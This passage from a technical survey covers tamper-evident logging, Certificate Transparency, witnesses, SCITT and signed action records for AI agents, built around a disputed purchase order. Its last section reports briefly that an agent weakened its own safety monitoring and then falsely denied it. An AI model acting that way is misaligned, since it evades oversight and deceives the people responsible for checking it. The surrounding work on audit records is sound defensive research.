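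Both systems returned to shared keys because public-key signatures are too slow for the kernel. Both systems also perform poorly on busy machines. Their designers reported overheads of around 10 percent, but Mishra and Sekar found that both made programs several times slower even on one core, and about 30 times slower on eight. The results differ because Mishra and Sekar used heavier workloads, with many times more events than the 4,000 a second in one of the original QuickLog2 tests. When they tested at the original rates, they reproduced the original results.

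*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that QuickLog2 lost at least 90 percent of the entries in six of seven stress tests, with no intruder involved. QuickLog2 builds on auditd, which discards entries when it can't keep up. These losses are worrying for anyone who relies on such a log as evidence.

Their own system, Nitro, runs as a small program that the kernel checks for safety before loading. Each processor core has its own key and running tag, so the cores don't wait for one another. Nitro also shortens the entries, from an average of 850 bytes to 24 in a simulated mail server. In the same stress tests, it lost at most 2.2 percent of entries, and its overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of earlier systems. Nitro occasionally saves a copy of the running tag, which it encrypts because an intruder who could read an old tag could cut the log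 back to that point. If someone alters the log, the auditor can find the last saved tag that still matches and rely on everything before it.

A faster variant, Nitro-R, discards events that repeat within a second, before authenticating anything. This saves a lot of space, but the parties may be arguing about a duplicate. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues recommend the full version for financial systems.

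Nitro authenticates an entry at once but may keep it in memory for about a second, where an intruder can still destroy it. If that happened to the order, an arbitrator would learn that entries were missing but not what they contained. Mishra and Sekar's WinSeal also sends entries to a remote server, usually within five milliseconds, which is faster than any of the exploits they timed. Sending alone added 9.5 percent to running time, and authentication raised this to 15 percent. They put Nitro's overhead at 6 percent, but the time its entries stay exposed at a thousand times WinSeal's. WinSeal also ties each key to an entry's sequence number, so a lost entry leaves a visible gap and later entries can still be verified. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, one lost entry makes every later check fail.

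Another option is special hardware, such as the separate audit device described in *HardLog*, which stores the most important events immediately. Protecting an agent's log is easier than protecting the logs in any of these systems, because the recorder handles far fewer events and can hold back an outgoing order until it has authenticated the entry. Sending commitments to an outside party every few seconds further shortens the time that entries are vulnerable.

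Forward-secure logging is widely used, though not always safely. Almost all modern Linux systems come with journald, a logger that can seal its entries with changing keys. Dörre and Ottenhues found several working attacks on this sealing, which they attribute to a gap between the cryptographic model and the way journald uses it. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a system that seals its audit logs at regular intervals, so the newest entries are unprotected until the next seal.

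### After the takeover

With all of these schemes, entries written after the takeover may still be false. Ma and Tsudik mention designs that renew the key with help from a remote server or secure hardware, but renewal only limits how long an attacker can use a stolen key.

The log may not show when the takeover happened. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder can leave the old entries alone and carry on writing normal-looking ones, or fake the signs of an attack hours after the real one. Fake signs of an attack at entry 500 would make the order at entry 320 look genuine even if the break-in came at entry 310. The purchasing service may prefer the earlier time and the supplier the later one, and they will need evidence from outside the log to settle when the break-in happened.

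## Certificate Transparency and other public logs

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), and investigators were left with evidence from machines the intruder had controlled. A CA signs certificates that state which public key belongs to which website. When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents its certificate to show that its key is the right one. Browsers trust many CAs and accept a certificate from any of them.

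*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), the report on the DigiNotar break-in, found that the intruder reached the CA servers on July 1 and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one that covered Google's subdomains. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google, until somebody posted it publicly on August 28. The victims' browsers had been checking with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, and these requests came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 percent in Iran.

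The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. DigiNotar kept most of its logs on the eight servers that the intruder had taken over, and the intruder had tampered with those logs. Suspicious entries could still hint at what had happened, but the investigators could not conclude anything from their absence. Several servers also held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's records. As a result, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, including the genuine ones. Google had no routine way to find out that a Dutch CA had issued a certificate in its name.

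### How a certificate gets into a log

Certificate Transparency (CT) puts certificates into append-only logs that anyone can read. Google engineers began designing it in 2011, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published it in June 2013 as RFC 6962. Version 2.0, the specification by Laurie and colleagues, formally replaced it in 2021 as RFC 9162, but the industry has not adopted the new version. The main steps are the same in both:

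1. Before it issues a certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to several logs, together with the certificates that link the CA to a root the log accepts. The log rejects submissions without such a link, which keeps out spam and shows which CA is responsible for each entry.
2. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is a signed promise to add the certificate to the log's Merkle tree within a set time, the maximum merge delay, which is usually 24 hours.
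3. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the website.
4. The log adds the entry and publishes a new signed tree head, which contains the root of the tree, its size and the time. The tree head is a commitment to every entry so far.
5. When somebody visits the site, the browser checks the SCTs and rejects the certificate if there are too few.

The promise lets a CA issue certificates without waiting for the log to update its tree. But a log may take 24 hours to add an entry and may then serve a tree head that is up to 24 hours old, so a false certificate can be in use for two days before anyone can find it in the log.

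Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer-lived one. At least two of the logs must have different operators, so a dishonest CA would need both operators' help to keep a certificate hidden. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it hasn't received an updated list of approved logs for 70 days, because an outdated browser would otherwise reject certificates that rely on newer logs. Firefox introduced a similar requirement on desktop in February 2025.

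### Who does the checking

The browser checks only that log operators have promised to publish the certificate. It can't check whether Google asked for it. Programs called monitors download every new entry, recompute the root, compare it with the tree head, and look for certificates covering particular domains. Large companies run their own monitors, and smaller ones can pay a service to alert them. The domain owner then checks whether it ordered the certificate. If it didn't, it can ask the CA to revoke the certificate, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the CA.

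Browser makers can also punish a CA by imposing stricter logging rules. Symantec, then a large CA, issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. After this became public, Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 1, 2016, almost two years before it required the same of all CAs.

Somebody also has to check that logs include the certificates they have promised to include. Once the merge delay has passed, anyone with an SCT can ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the log can't produce one, the SCT is signed evidence that it broke its promise. But a browser that asks for a proof reveals to the log which site its user has visited, so it is better for the website to supply the proof. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) reports that Chrome began auditing SCTs in March 2021. A year later, Google dropped its rule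 that every certificate must appear in at least one log run by Google.

Most recorded log failures are operational. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) mentions several incidents in which important logs exceeded the merge delay. Browsers can stop trusting a log for this, which disrupts every website that relies on its SCTs. Other logs have published inconsistent lists of the roots they accept.

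### Split views, gossip and witnesses

None of these checks would detect a split view. A log could show the victims in Iran a tree that contains the false Google certificate and show Google a tree without it. Laurie and colleagues concede that users therefore have to treat every log as a trusted third party.

Users could detect a log that shows them different versions by comparing the tree heads they have received, which is called gossip. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three ways to do this. Browsers could return signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) to the websites they came from, share tree heads through web servers, or report what they had seen to an auditor they trusted. The proposal expired, and the IETF lists it as "Dead". Gossip is complicated to deploy, and browsers that share what they have seen may reveal which sites their users visit.

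Witnesses avoid the need for browsers to talk to one another. A witness is an outside server that countersigns a log's tree heads:

1. The log sends the witness its new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last one that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, signs the new tree head, and stores it in place of the old one.
3. Users accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

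An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories. According to the specification *tlog witness*, a witness needs to store only the latest tree head for each log, so one witness can serve many logs. Sigsum is a log design that includes witnessing from the start.

transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that users can require signatures from N of a fixed set of M witnesses. Two conflicting tree heads would each need N signatures, so at least 2N − M witnesses would have to sign both. If users require three of five, one dishonest witness may be enough for a split view. Requiring four of five raises that number to three, but the log then halts when two witnesses are offline.

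Witnesses don't judge what a log contains. They would have countersigned a tree that included all 531 false DigiNotar certificates, as long as everyone saw the same tree. Monitors are still needed to find false entries.

Public witnesses were still at an early stage in the first half of 2026. The website transparency.dev listed Google's witnesses in a staging environment, with a production version in preparation. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page listed a staging witness, which the company had tested with 50,000 logs, and a production witness under construction.

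### Certificate logs in 2026

The original design became too expensive as the number of certificates grew. Let's Encrypt, a CA that also runs logs, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Aas reports that its older logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud computing. Operators split their logs into shards by certificate expiry date, but each of Let's Encrypt's shards still grew to between 7 and 10 terabytes. One test log failed when it reached its database's 16-terabyte limit. Monitors that tried to download whole logs overloaded the servers, and limits on downloads then delayed the discovery of false certificates.

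Static logs solve much of this by publishing the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each with 256 hashes or certificates. A full tile never changes, so any web server can store and serve copies. The reader assembles the proofs from the tiles. A static log also adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the SCT, which removes the merge delay. According to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, the first such log costs about $10,000 a year to run.

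Chrome initially accepted static logs only if a certificate also had an SCT from a log of the older type. In November 2025, DeBlasio's *Discussion* proposed dropping this condition because Chrome had by then approved static logs from three operators. Let's Encrypt scheduled its older logs for shutdown on February 28, 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only static ones.

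Operators also close shards whose certificates have expired. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announces this for the 2025 shards. The mailing-list thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* includes a complaint that some operators have shut logs before browsers retired them, which could leave monitors unable to see certificates that browsers still trust. Few people need the record of an expired certificate, but a dispute over an agent's order for 500 units might reach an arbitrator years later, so a log of agents' orders would have to stay available for much longer.

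The next change merges the certificate with the log. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are large, and a certificate with its SCTs needs several. In the Merkle Tree Certificates of Benjamin and colleagues, the CA signs one tree head for a large batch of certificates, and each website sends the browser an inclusion proof. *Google’s Merkle Tree (MTC) Gambit to Quantum-Proof HTTPS* (2026) reports that authenticating a site can take as little as 736 bytes, compared with about 14,700 for conventional certificates with quantum-resistant signatures. This design also prevents a CA from issuing a valid certificate without logging it.

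Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes tests on real traffic with Cloudflare, in which an ordinary certificate backs up each new one. Google plans the first public certificates for early 2027 and wants to settle by the third quarter how other CAs can join. In *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, Clements (2026) invited CAs and log operators to apply from July 2026 to have test versions of their countersigning services included in Chrome.

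### Software, messaging keys and supply chains

The same kind of log can protect software downloads. Google's checksum database for the Go programming language records the name, version and hash of every published package version it observes. If an attacker replaces a package, its hash no longer matches the log. Valsorda notes that, unlike in CT, Google both produces the entries and runs the log, and users' software checks inclusion proofs instead of relying on promises. Sigstore, a Linux Foundation project, records software signatures in a public log called Rekor. When the project began, Jan_Zerebecki noted in a reader comment on the news site LWN (*Transparency*, 2021) that its underlying log software did not yet protect against split views.

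Messaging services have a different problem, because their users' entries are private. A service tells Alice which public key belongs to Bob. If it gives her a key of its own instead, it can read her messages to him. With key transparency, the service commits to everyone's keys in a log, and Bob's app regularly checks that the entry under his name is his key, so nobody has to read the whole directory. According to the IETF's *Updates in Witness Ecosystem* (2024), users' own devices usually do this checking for privacy reasons, while a third party audits the structure of the log and witnesses can countersign it.

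The IETF has also published a general version, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which became RFC 9943 in 2026, describe how it works:

1. An issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a list of the components in a piece of software.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which it must also publish in the log.
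3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a signed inclusion proof.
4. Anyone who later receives the statement can check this proof without contacting the service.

In SCITT, the proof is called a receipt, but it shows only that the statement is in the log, not that a trading partner received it. Issuers can keep large or confidential statements private by registering only a hash. Birkholz and colleagues describe CT as a special case of SCITT in which CAs are the issuers and certificates are the statements. They also warn that an issuer can register a false statement or choose not to register a true one. Unless the registration policy guarantees otherwise, statements may appear in the log in a different sequence from the one in which the issuers signed them. This would matter if the planning agent's correction and the ordering agent's order reached the log within seconds of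 each other.

### How far the model fits agents

The purchasing service could be required to register its agents' orders in such a log. Certificate Transparency works because browsers reject unlogged certificates, certificates are public anyway, and domain owners know which ones they requested.

For some actions, the recipient could refuse as the browser does. The supplier's agent could reject any order that arrives without a SCITT receipt, and Birkholz and colleagues advise recipients to reject unregistered statements. But the supplier wants the sale, so it has a reason to accept the order anyway. A few browser makers can impose a rule on almost every website, while nobody has that kind of power over industrial suppliers. A large marketplace or payment company might come close. Other actions, such as reading a customer file or deleting a backup on the operator's own system, have no outside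 recipient who could demand a receipt.

Orders are also private. Every visitor to a website receives its certificate, so publishing the certificate gives away little. Still, some companies wanted to keep domain names secret, and until June 2026 DigiCert let customers leave certificates out of the logs, though browsers would then show warnings. If a firm published an order for 500 units at 40 euros, competitors would learn what it buys and what it pays. Logging only a hash of the order would hide this, but then only people who already had the order could check the entry, so strangers could not spot a bad order.

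The employee's firm would recognize an order for 20,000 euros as over its limit, if it could find the entry under its name. It would have more trouble spotting an order for 50 units of the wrong part, which looks like any other purchase. The firm might also find a bad order too late. A false certificate can be dangerous for months, so finding it after a day still helps, but the supplier may have shipped the 500 units by then.

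Key transparency therefore seems a better model for agents than CT. Each party would check the entries made in its own name, outsiders would see only hashes, and witnesses would make sure that everyone had the same log. The firm would still have to check its own entries, because no outsider could do it for the firm.

Several proposals from 2026 build on SCITT. The most detailed is *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026). An agent's operator signs a record of every "material action", which includes payments, contracts, access to regulated data, and changes to outside systems that are hard to undo. An independent custodian runs the log and rejects any record that doesn't link to the previous one, has the wrong sequence number, or arrives more than 300 seconds after the operator's software captured the action. In the running example, the custodian would have a record of the 500-unit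 order within five minutes.

Emirdag's proposal lacks two of the conditions that make Certificate Transparency work. Access to the log requires permission, so there are no public monitors. The operator also records each action after it is complete, so the supplier's agent cannot ask for a receipt before accepting the order, although the supplier could wait for one before shipping.

Emirdag says the proposal's guarantees are void if the operator and the custodian are the same entity, and that the two could jointly invent, suppress or alter records without being detected by anyone who relies only on the custodian's receipts. The proposal requires the custodian to show everyone the same history but does not include witnesses to enforce this. Witnesses would expose a split view or a later rewrite, but not a record that the operator and custodian invented from the start. The proposal also uses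 a hash chain instead of CT's tree, so proofs for old orders are long.

Other drafts address different parts of the problem. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, models a log for agents directly on CT and issues SCITT receipts. The IETF's *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026) defines a receipt for each action and notes that A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, explicitly leaves out non-repudiation. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) covers records of whole conversations. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, add remote attestation, which is evidence about the software and hardware that produced a record. They also want records to show how an agent's authority changes over time, which matters when one agent delegates to another.

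All five are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed, and none has become a standard. At least one company already sells a service based on the idea. Pico announced in *AgentLair Now Issues Verifiable Agent Receipts via SCITT* that every agent action on the AgentLair platform gets a receipt that outsiders can verify. AgentLair runs the log itself, so a customer in a dispute with the company would still have to rely on its log.

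## Signed action records for agents

A tamper-evident log can still leave out the details a firm needs. If the purchasing service's log contains only the line "order sent, status OK", the firm can check that nobody has altered the line, but it doesn't know how many units the agent ordered or who asked for them. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder therefore specifies what an entry has to contain. Each action gets one record with eight fields, from what the model proposed to what happened as a result.

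Suppose again that the planning agent asked for 50 units and the ordering agent ordered 500. The ordering agent's record might look like this:

| Field | Record of the disputed order |
|---|---|
| Intent | Use the ordering tool to buy 500 units at 40 euros each |
| Policy evaluation | Supplier is on the approved list: allow (policy version 7). No rule on amounts |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | Message to the supplier's agent: 500 units at 40 euros each |
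| Effects | Reply from the supplier's agent: accepted, total 20,000 euros |
| Context | Hashes of the planning agent's instruction and the supplier's quote; live system, not a test |
| Code | Hashes of the agent program, the ordering tool and the installed packages |
| Delegation | Asked by the planning agent; hash of the matching entry in its log; scope "buy parts", no limit stated |

The intent and execution fields both contain 500 units, so the wrong number was already in the model's proposal. If the intent were 50 and the execution 500, the fault would lie in the software between the model and the supplier. The firm can also hash its own copy of the instruction to buy 50 units. If the result matches the hash in the context field, the correct number reached the ordering agent. The policy field shows that the service never checked the amount.

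The intent field holds only the tool's name and arguments, so the record doesn't show the reason for the extra zero. Bindschaedler and colleagues left out the model's reasoning because its form varies between providers and versions, it may expose private or proprietary material, and providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

All of this assumes that the recorder is honest. The approval field is ordinary text, so it could name a manager who never saw the order. For real use, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action, and that a company delegating to another company's agent issue a signed statement of the authority it passes on. Another weakness is that the recorder can finish the record only after the order has gone out, because the record includes the supplier's reply.

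### Putting the record into fixed bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and the same record can take many different forms as bytes. Here are two versions of the order in JSON, a text format that much agent software uses:

```
{"quantity": 500, "price": 40}
{"price":40.0,"quantity":500}
```

Two records can describe the same purchase but have completely different hashes. If a firm's database reorders the fields when it saves a record, the hash check will fail even though nobody has changed the purchase details. The parties therefore need a canonical form, a set of rules that turns each record into exactly one string of bytes.

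The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* contains the usual rules for JSON. They sort fields by name and write numbers the way JavaScript does, so both lines above become `{"price":40,"quantity":500}`. The document is informational, not an official internet standard.

Bindschaedler and colleagues instead use CBOR, a binary format for the same kinds of data. According to an IETF draft, deterministic CBOR generally requires using the preferred encoding of each value, stating lengths in advance, and sorting fields by the bytes of their encoded names. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this avoids JSON's problems with decimal numbers, field order and variant forms of Unicode text.

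That argument is stronger against ordinary JSON than against canonical JSON, which already fixes field order and number format. Deterministic CBOR still leaves some decisions to each application, such as whether 40 and 40.0 should produce the same bytes, so *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025) and *dCBOR* (McNally, 2025) both propose tighter rules. Either format will work for the disputed order if all three companies follow the same rules, but an arbitrator will find JSON easier to read.

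Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, avoids part of the problem by having the recorder hash the previous record exactly as it stands in the file. An auditor can then check the chain without a canonical form, though the signatures still need one. Sahu recommends writing amounts as whole numbers of a small unit, such as 4,000 cents for 40 euros, because programs differ in how they print fractions.

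### From one record to a blockchain

The Flight Recorder combines the structures described earlier. For each action, it stores the full content separately and puts the content's hash in a short record, together with a sequence number, the time and the name of the tool. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the hash of the previous short record to the new one, which forms a hash chain.
2. After a fixed number of records, 100 in most of the tests, it builds a Merkle tree over the batch. The root of batch t is M_t.
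3. It joins this root to the value for the previous batch and hashes the two: R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1}). In the first batch, 32 zero bytes take the place of the missing earlier value.
4. It sends R_t to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and that no single company can rewrite. A small program on the blockchain, called a contract, stores R_t with a pointer to the previous value, the batch number, the sender's address and the time.

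Anchoring means storing a commitment where the log's operator can't change it. Each R_t depends on the one before, so the service can't remove a whole batch without leaving a visible gap.

To check the order, the firm needs the short record, its Merkle proof and the previous R value. It recomputes M_t and then R_t, and compares R_t with the value on the blockchain. A match shows that the record is unchanged without revealing what the agent did. If the service also hands over the full content, which it can encrypt separately for each event, the firm hashes the content and compares the result with the hash in the record.

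The prototype fills incomplete trees by repeating the last entry, so it has the same problem with duplicates as Bitcoin. The sequence numbers would reveal a repeated record if the verifier checks them.

### What the evaluation measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the system, starting with plain JSON logging and adding one layer at a time. In runs of 10,000 artificial events, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as overhead. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close the batch and sign the blockchain transaction, which it could do in the background.

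Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a layer-2 network, a cheaper blockchain that settles its accounts on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They calculated the layer-2 figure by measuring 100 transactions on a test network and applying assumed layer-2 prices.

Smaller batches cost more but leave new entries unprotected for less time. At one event per second, a batch of 100 closes after 100 seconds, while a batch of 1,000 takes about 17 minutes. If a purchasing agent wrote only 100 entries a day, an order in a batch of 100 could wait almost a day for its anchor, and the service could rewrite it in the meantime. At the same assumed prices, anchoring each order separately would cost about a quarter of a cent, which seems well worth it for a purchase of 20,000 euros.

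The detection test covered four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in the log:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. But the percentages add little to what the cryptography already guarantees. The chain scored 90 percent because one of the ten positions was the last event, which has no later record to expose a change. With a hundred positions, it would have scored 99 percent.

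The simulated attacker also left the later hashes unchanged, whereas the purchasing service would recompute them, and only the anchored root would then expose the change. The test does show that the prototype's verifier handles these cases correctly. This matters because the attacks on journald exploited the way the software used a sound scheme. Bindschaedler and colleagues list several dangers they did not test, including mistakes in key management, hostile inputs and blockchain entries that are later reversed.

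They also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the causes. In one scenario, a malicious document had led an agent to take a destructive action. A keyword search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 events, one of them relevant (precision 0.013). A search for the delegation behind the action returned 13 events, also with one relevant (precision 0.077). Searching the structured fields returned only the relevant event both times (precision 1.0).

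The improvement comes from named fields and a better way to search them. Hashes and blockchains contributed nothing to it, so a well-organized ordinary database might do as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the result partly reflects the search software, and that they wrote the questions themselves instead of asking investigators to work on real incidents.

The only real data were 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, used to check speed and storage. None of these events involved a delegation or an approval, so the fields that matter most for the 20,000-euro order have been tried only on invented data.

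### Where to lodge the commitment

A blockchain is one of several places for a commitment. The operator can sign it and send it to the other parties, or submit it to a transparency log. It can also use a timestamping authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare these options on paper, without building the alternatives:

| Method | Whom or what a verifier must trust | What the parties must agree on first | Does the commitment survive the operator's failure? | Cost |
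|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's signature | The holder of the signing key | The operator's key | If others received it | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | If others hold copies | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | If others hold copies | Low |
| Public blockchain | The blockchain keeps running and its entries stay final | Nothing | Yes | Medium |

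Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that only the blockchain works without prior agreement. This is true of where the commitment is stored, but the firm must still know which contract and sender address belong to the purchasing service. They suggest that the operator publish both in a signed statement. If the service gave the firm one address and the supplier another, it could again present a split view by keeping two logs, each with a flawless series of anchors. Their rule that the earlier of two conflicting entries counts would not prevent this, because it applies only to entries from the same address.

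The parties also need a way to obtain the records, because a firm can't check an order against a root on a blockchain without the order and its proof. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this requires a separate arrangement. Someone must also check for late anchors, because an operator could wait to see how a deal turns out before committing to a version of events.

The comparison also seems a little unfair to the other methods. An arbitrator can check a timestamping authority's signature even if the firm never agreed to use that authority. The arbitrator only needs to trust the authority once the dispute has started, and must likewise decide whether to trust the blockchain. The blockchain's real advantage is that forging a date would require more than one dishonest company. A transparency log with several independent witnesses offers much the same protection against later changes.

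Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They say a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already share an auditor. The firm and the purchasing service have a contract and could name a timestamping authority in it. The supplier may deal with the service only once, so a blockchain is more useful to it.

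*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), another design with blockchain anchoring, has the more modest aim of letting an investigator check whether a record still matches its commitment. One threat it considers is an agent carrying out a different action from the one approved. Anchoring can't prevent that, but a record with separate fields for approval and execution could reveal it.

### Other record formats

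Many common formats have been proposed. Sahu's draft, Agent Action Receipts, cites seven others that sign or chain records of agents' actions. It and Sharif's Agent Audit Trail are two of the more detailed formats. Both are Internet-Drafts whose current versions date from August 2026. They are individual submissions, which anyone can post, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) requires twelve fields in every record. The newest field shows whether the recorder wrote the record before, during or after the action. The first version, from March, lacked this field, so readers could mistake a log written after the event for proof that a policy check had blocked or allowed an action. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the current version requires two records for a payment, one for the decision to allow it and one for the result. Delegating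 to another agent also requires a record in advance.

If the purchasing service followed this rule, its recorder would have logged the decision to buy before the order went out. However, the recorder fills in this field itself, and a hash chain can't show that a record marked "before" was written before the action. The service could get an outside timestamp for the record and compare it with the time the supplier received the order. Sharif makes such timestamps optional and estimates that each takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

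Sharif's format also stores hashes instead of raw inputs, outputs and tool parameters. A record of the disputed order would not contain the number 500, though an optional cost field could show 20,000 euros, so somebody would have to keep the order itself elsewhere. For agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, the draft recommends an independent recorder, on the grounds that it has no incentive to omit or alter records. This is unconvincing if the recorder is a gateway that belongs to the purchasing service, which has an obvious incentive to do so.

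Signatures are optional in Sharif's format and mandatory in Sahu's. In Sahu's, the software that enforces policy on the agent signs each receipt, and anyone with the receipts and the public key can check them offline. The firm must get that key from somewhere other than the log, since a forger could put their own key in the log. Sahu's format also requires an outside anchor wherever users need to detect a shortened log. Commercial software for macOS already uses the format.

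*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a trail that records changes to the system itself. It covers a model's training, testing and release, later changes to its settings, and the people who approved each step or waived a requirement. If an engineer had changed the ordering agent's instructions a week before the purchase, this trail would show the change and who had authorized it. The Flight Recorder's code field could then help tie the order to a particular version of the software.

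Ojewale and colleagues' prototype is a small Python library that writes a hash-chained file. They say that replaying such a chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the trail. The claim about shortening holds only if someone outside the system has a commitment to an entry after the point where the trail was cut.

The formats compare as follows:

| | Flight Recorder | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Action Receipts | Ojewale and colleagues |
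|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a record | An action and its result | A step, before, during or after it happens | An action or policy decision | A change, test, approval or use of a model |
| Form of the bytes | Deterministic CBOR | Canonical JSON | Its own JSON rules | JSON, no canonical form specified |
| Signature on each record | No | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Outside commitment | Blockchain, for each batch | Optional | Optional | Optional |
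| Link to the agent that set the task | Hash of an entry in that agent's log | In that agent's own delegation record | None required | None required |

A shared format would be most useful when several companies' logs have to be combined. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to set up a working group on common audit records (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined on July 6.

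A September draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The fault could lie with the user's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's. In the proposed system, each party records its own side of the interaction, and a shared identifier links the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself cannot, on its own, provide non-repudiation to outsiders. If an order is disputed, an arbitrator could compare the purchasing service's record of what it sent with the supplier's record of what it received.

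## Actions that never reach the log

If the purchasing service's recorder never wrote an entry for the 500-unit order, the service's hash chain would still verify. An auditor can test integrity with just the log and an old commitment, but testing completeness also requires knowing what the agent did, and auditors usually learn that from the log. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, cites an IETF draft noting that checking the records can't reveal whether an action went unrecorded.

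Entries often go missing without anyone trying to hide anything. Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against an organization's rules, keeps its decision log in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. Shaw also mentions a gateway for language models whose first audit queue silently lost data in production. Many designers accept such losses to avoid stalling the agent. The Agent Flight Recorder protects the events it records but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

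### Where a recorder can sit

An agent's action passes through several places where somebody could record it:

| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The plan and reasons the model states | Whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong | The operator, though the model writes the text |
| The software that runs the agent | Model replies, tool calls, approvals | What a tool does after the call | The operator |
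| A gateway in front of the tools | Each call that passes through it, with the reply | Calls that take another route | The operator or an outside company |
| The operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The content of encrypted messages, events on other machines | Whoever administers the machine |
| The tool provider or counterparty | The request as it arrived, and its effect | Earlier steps, and agents further up the chain | An outside party with its own interests |

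An auditor shouldn't rely on an agent's own report, even though it may be the only record of the agent's reasons. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. The software that runs the agent is a better source, though the *Hearsay* experiments showed that it can also leave things out.

A gateway is a natural place for a recorder because *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* already treats each tool call as the point at which a system should check the agent's authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a record of every decision that is "complete by construction". That can be true only of decisions made inside the architecture, because an action that bypasses the checkpoint produces no decision to record.

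Recording actions in the operating system helps with this problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) lists probes on system calls as a defense for agents, and Shaw cites guardscope, a tool that uses kernel records to test which of an agent's actions a control actually checked. But for the disputed order, a recorder like this might show only an encrypted connection to the supplier, without the number 500.

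The supplier has the order itself, but it also gains if the number is 500. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a "second writer", such as a gateway the agent doesn't control, for every kind of consequential action, and regularly comparing its record with the agent's log. For purchases, a gateway run by someone other than the purchasing service, together with the supplier's record, would cover most of what the parties might dispute.

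### Counters and regular entries

Numbering the actions is the simplest way to expose a missing entry. If a gateway numbers every outgoing order and the purchasing service's log skips from order 41 to order 43, the auditor knows that order 42 is missing. The numbers must come from something other than the recorder, because a recorder that numbers its own entries leaves no gap when it misses an action. A missing entry at the end of the log leaves no gap either, so the auditor also needs the latest number from the gateway.

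The recorder can also write a short entry at fixed intervals, even when the agent is idle, so that missing entries don't look like inactivity. Suppose it writes one every minute that includes the number of entries so far, and sends an outside party a commitment. If the entries from 10:03 to 10:09 are missing, the firm knows that an order placed at 10:06 may be missing from the log too. But a recorder that writes on schedule may still miss an action that bypasses it.

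### Comparing two parties' logs

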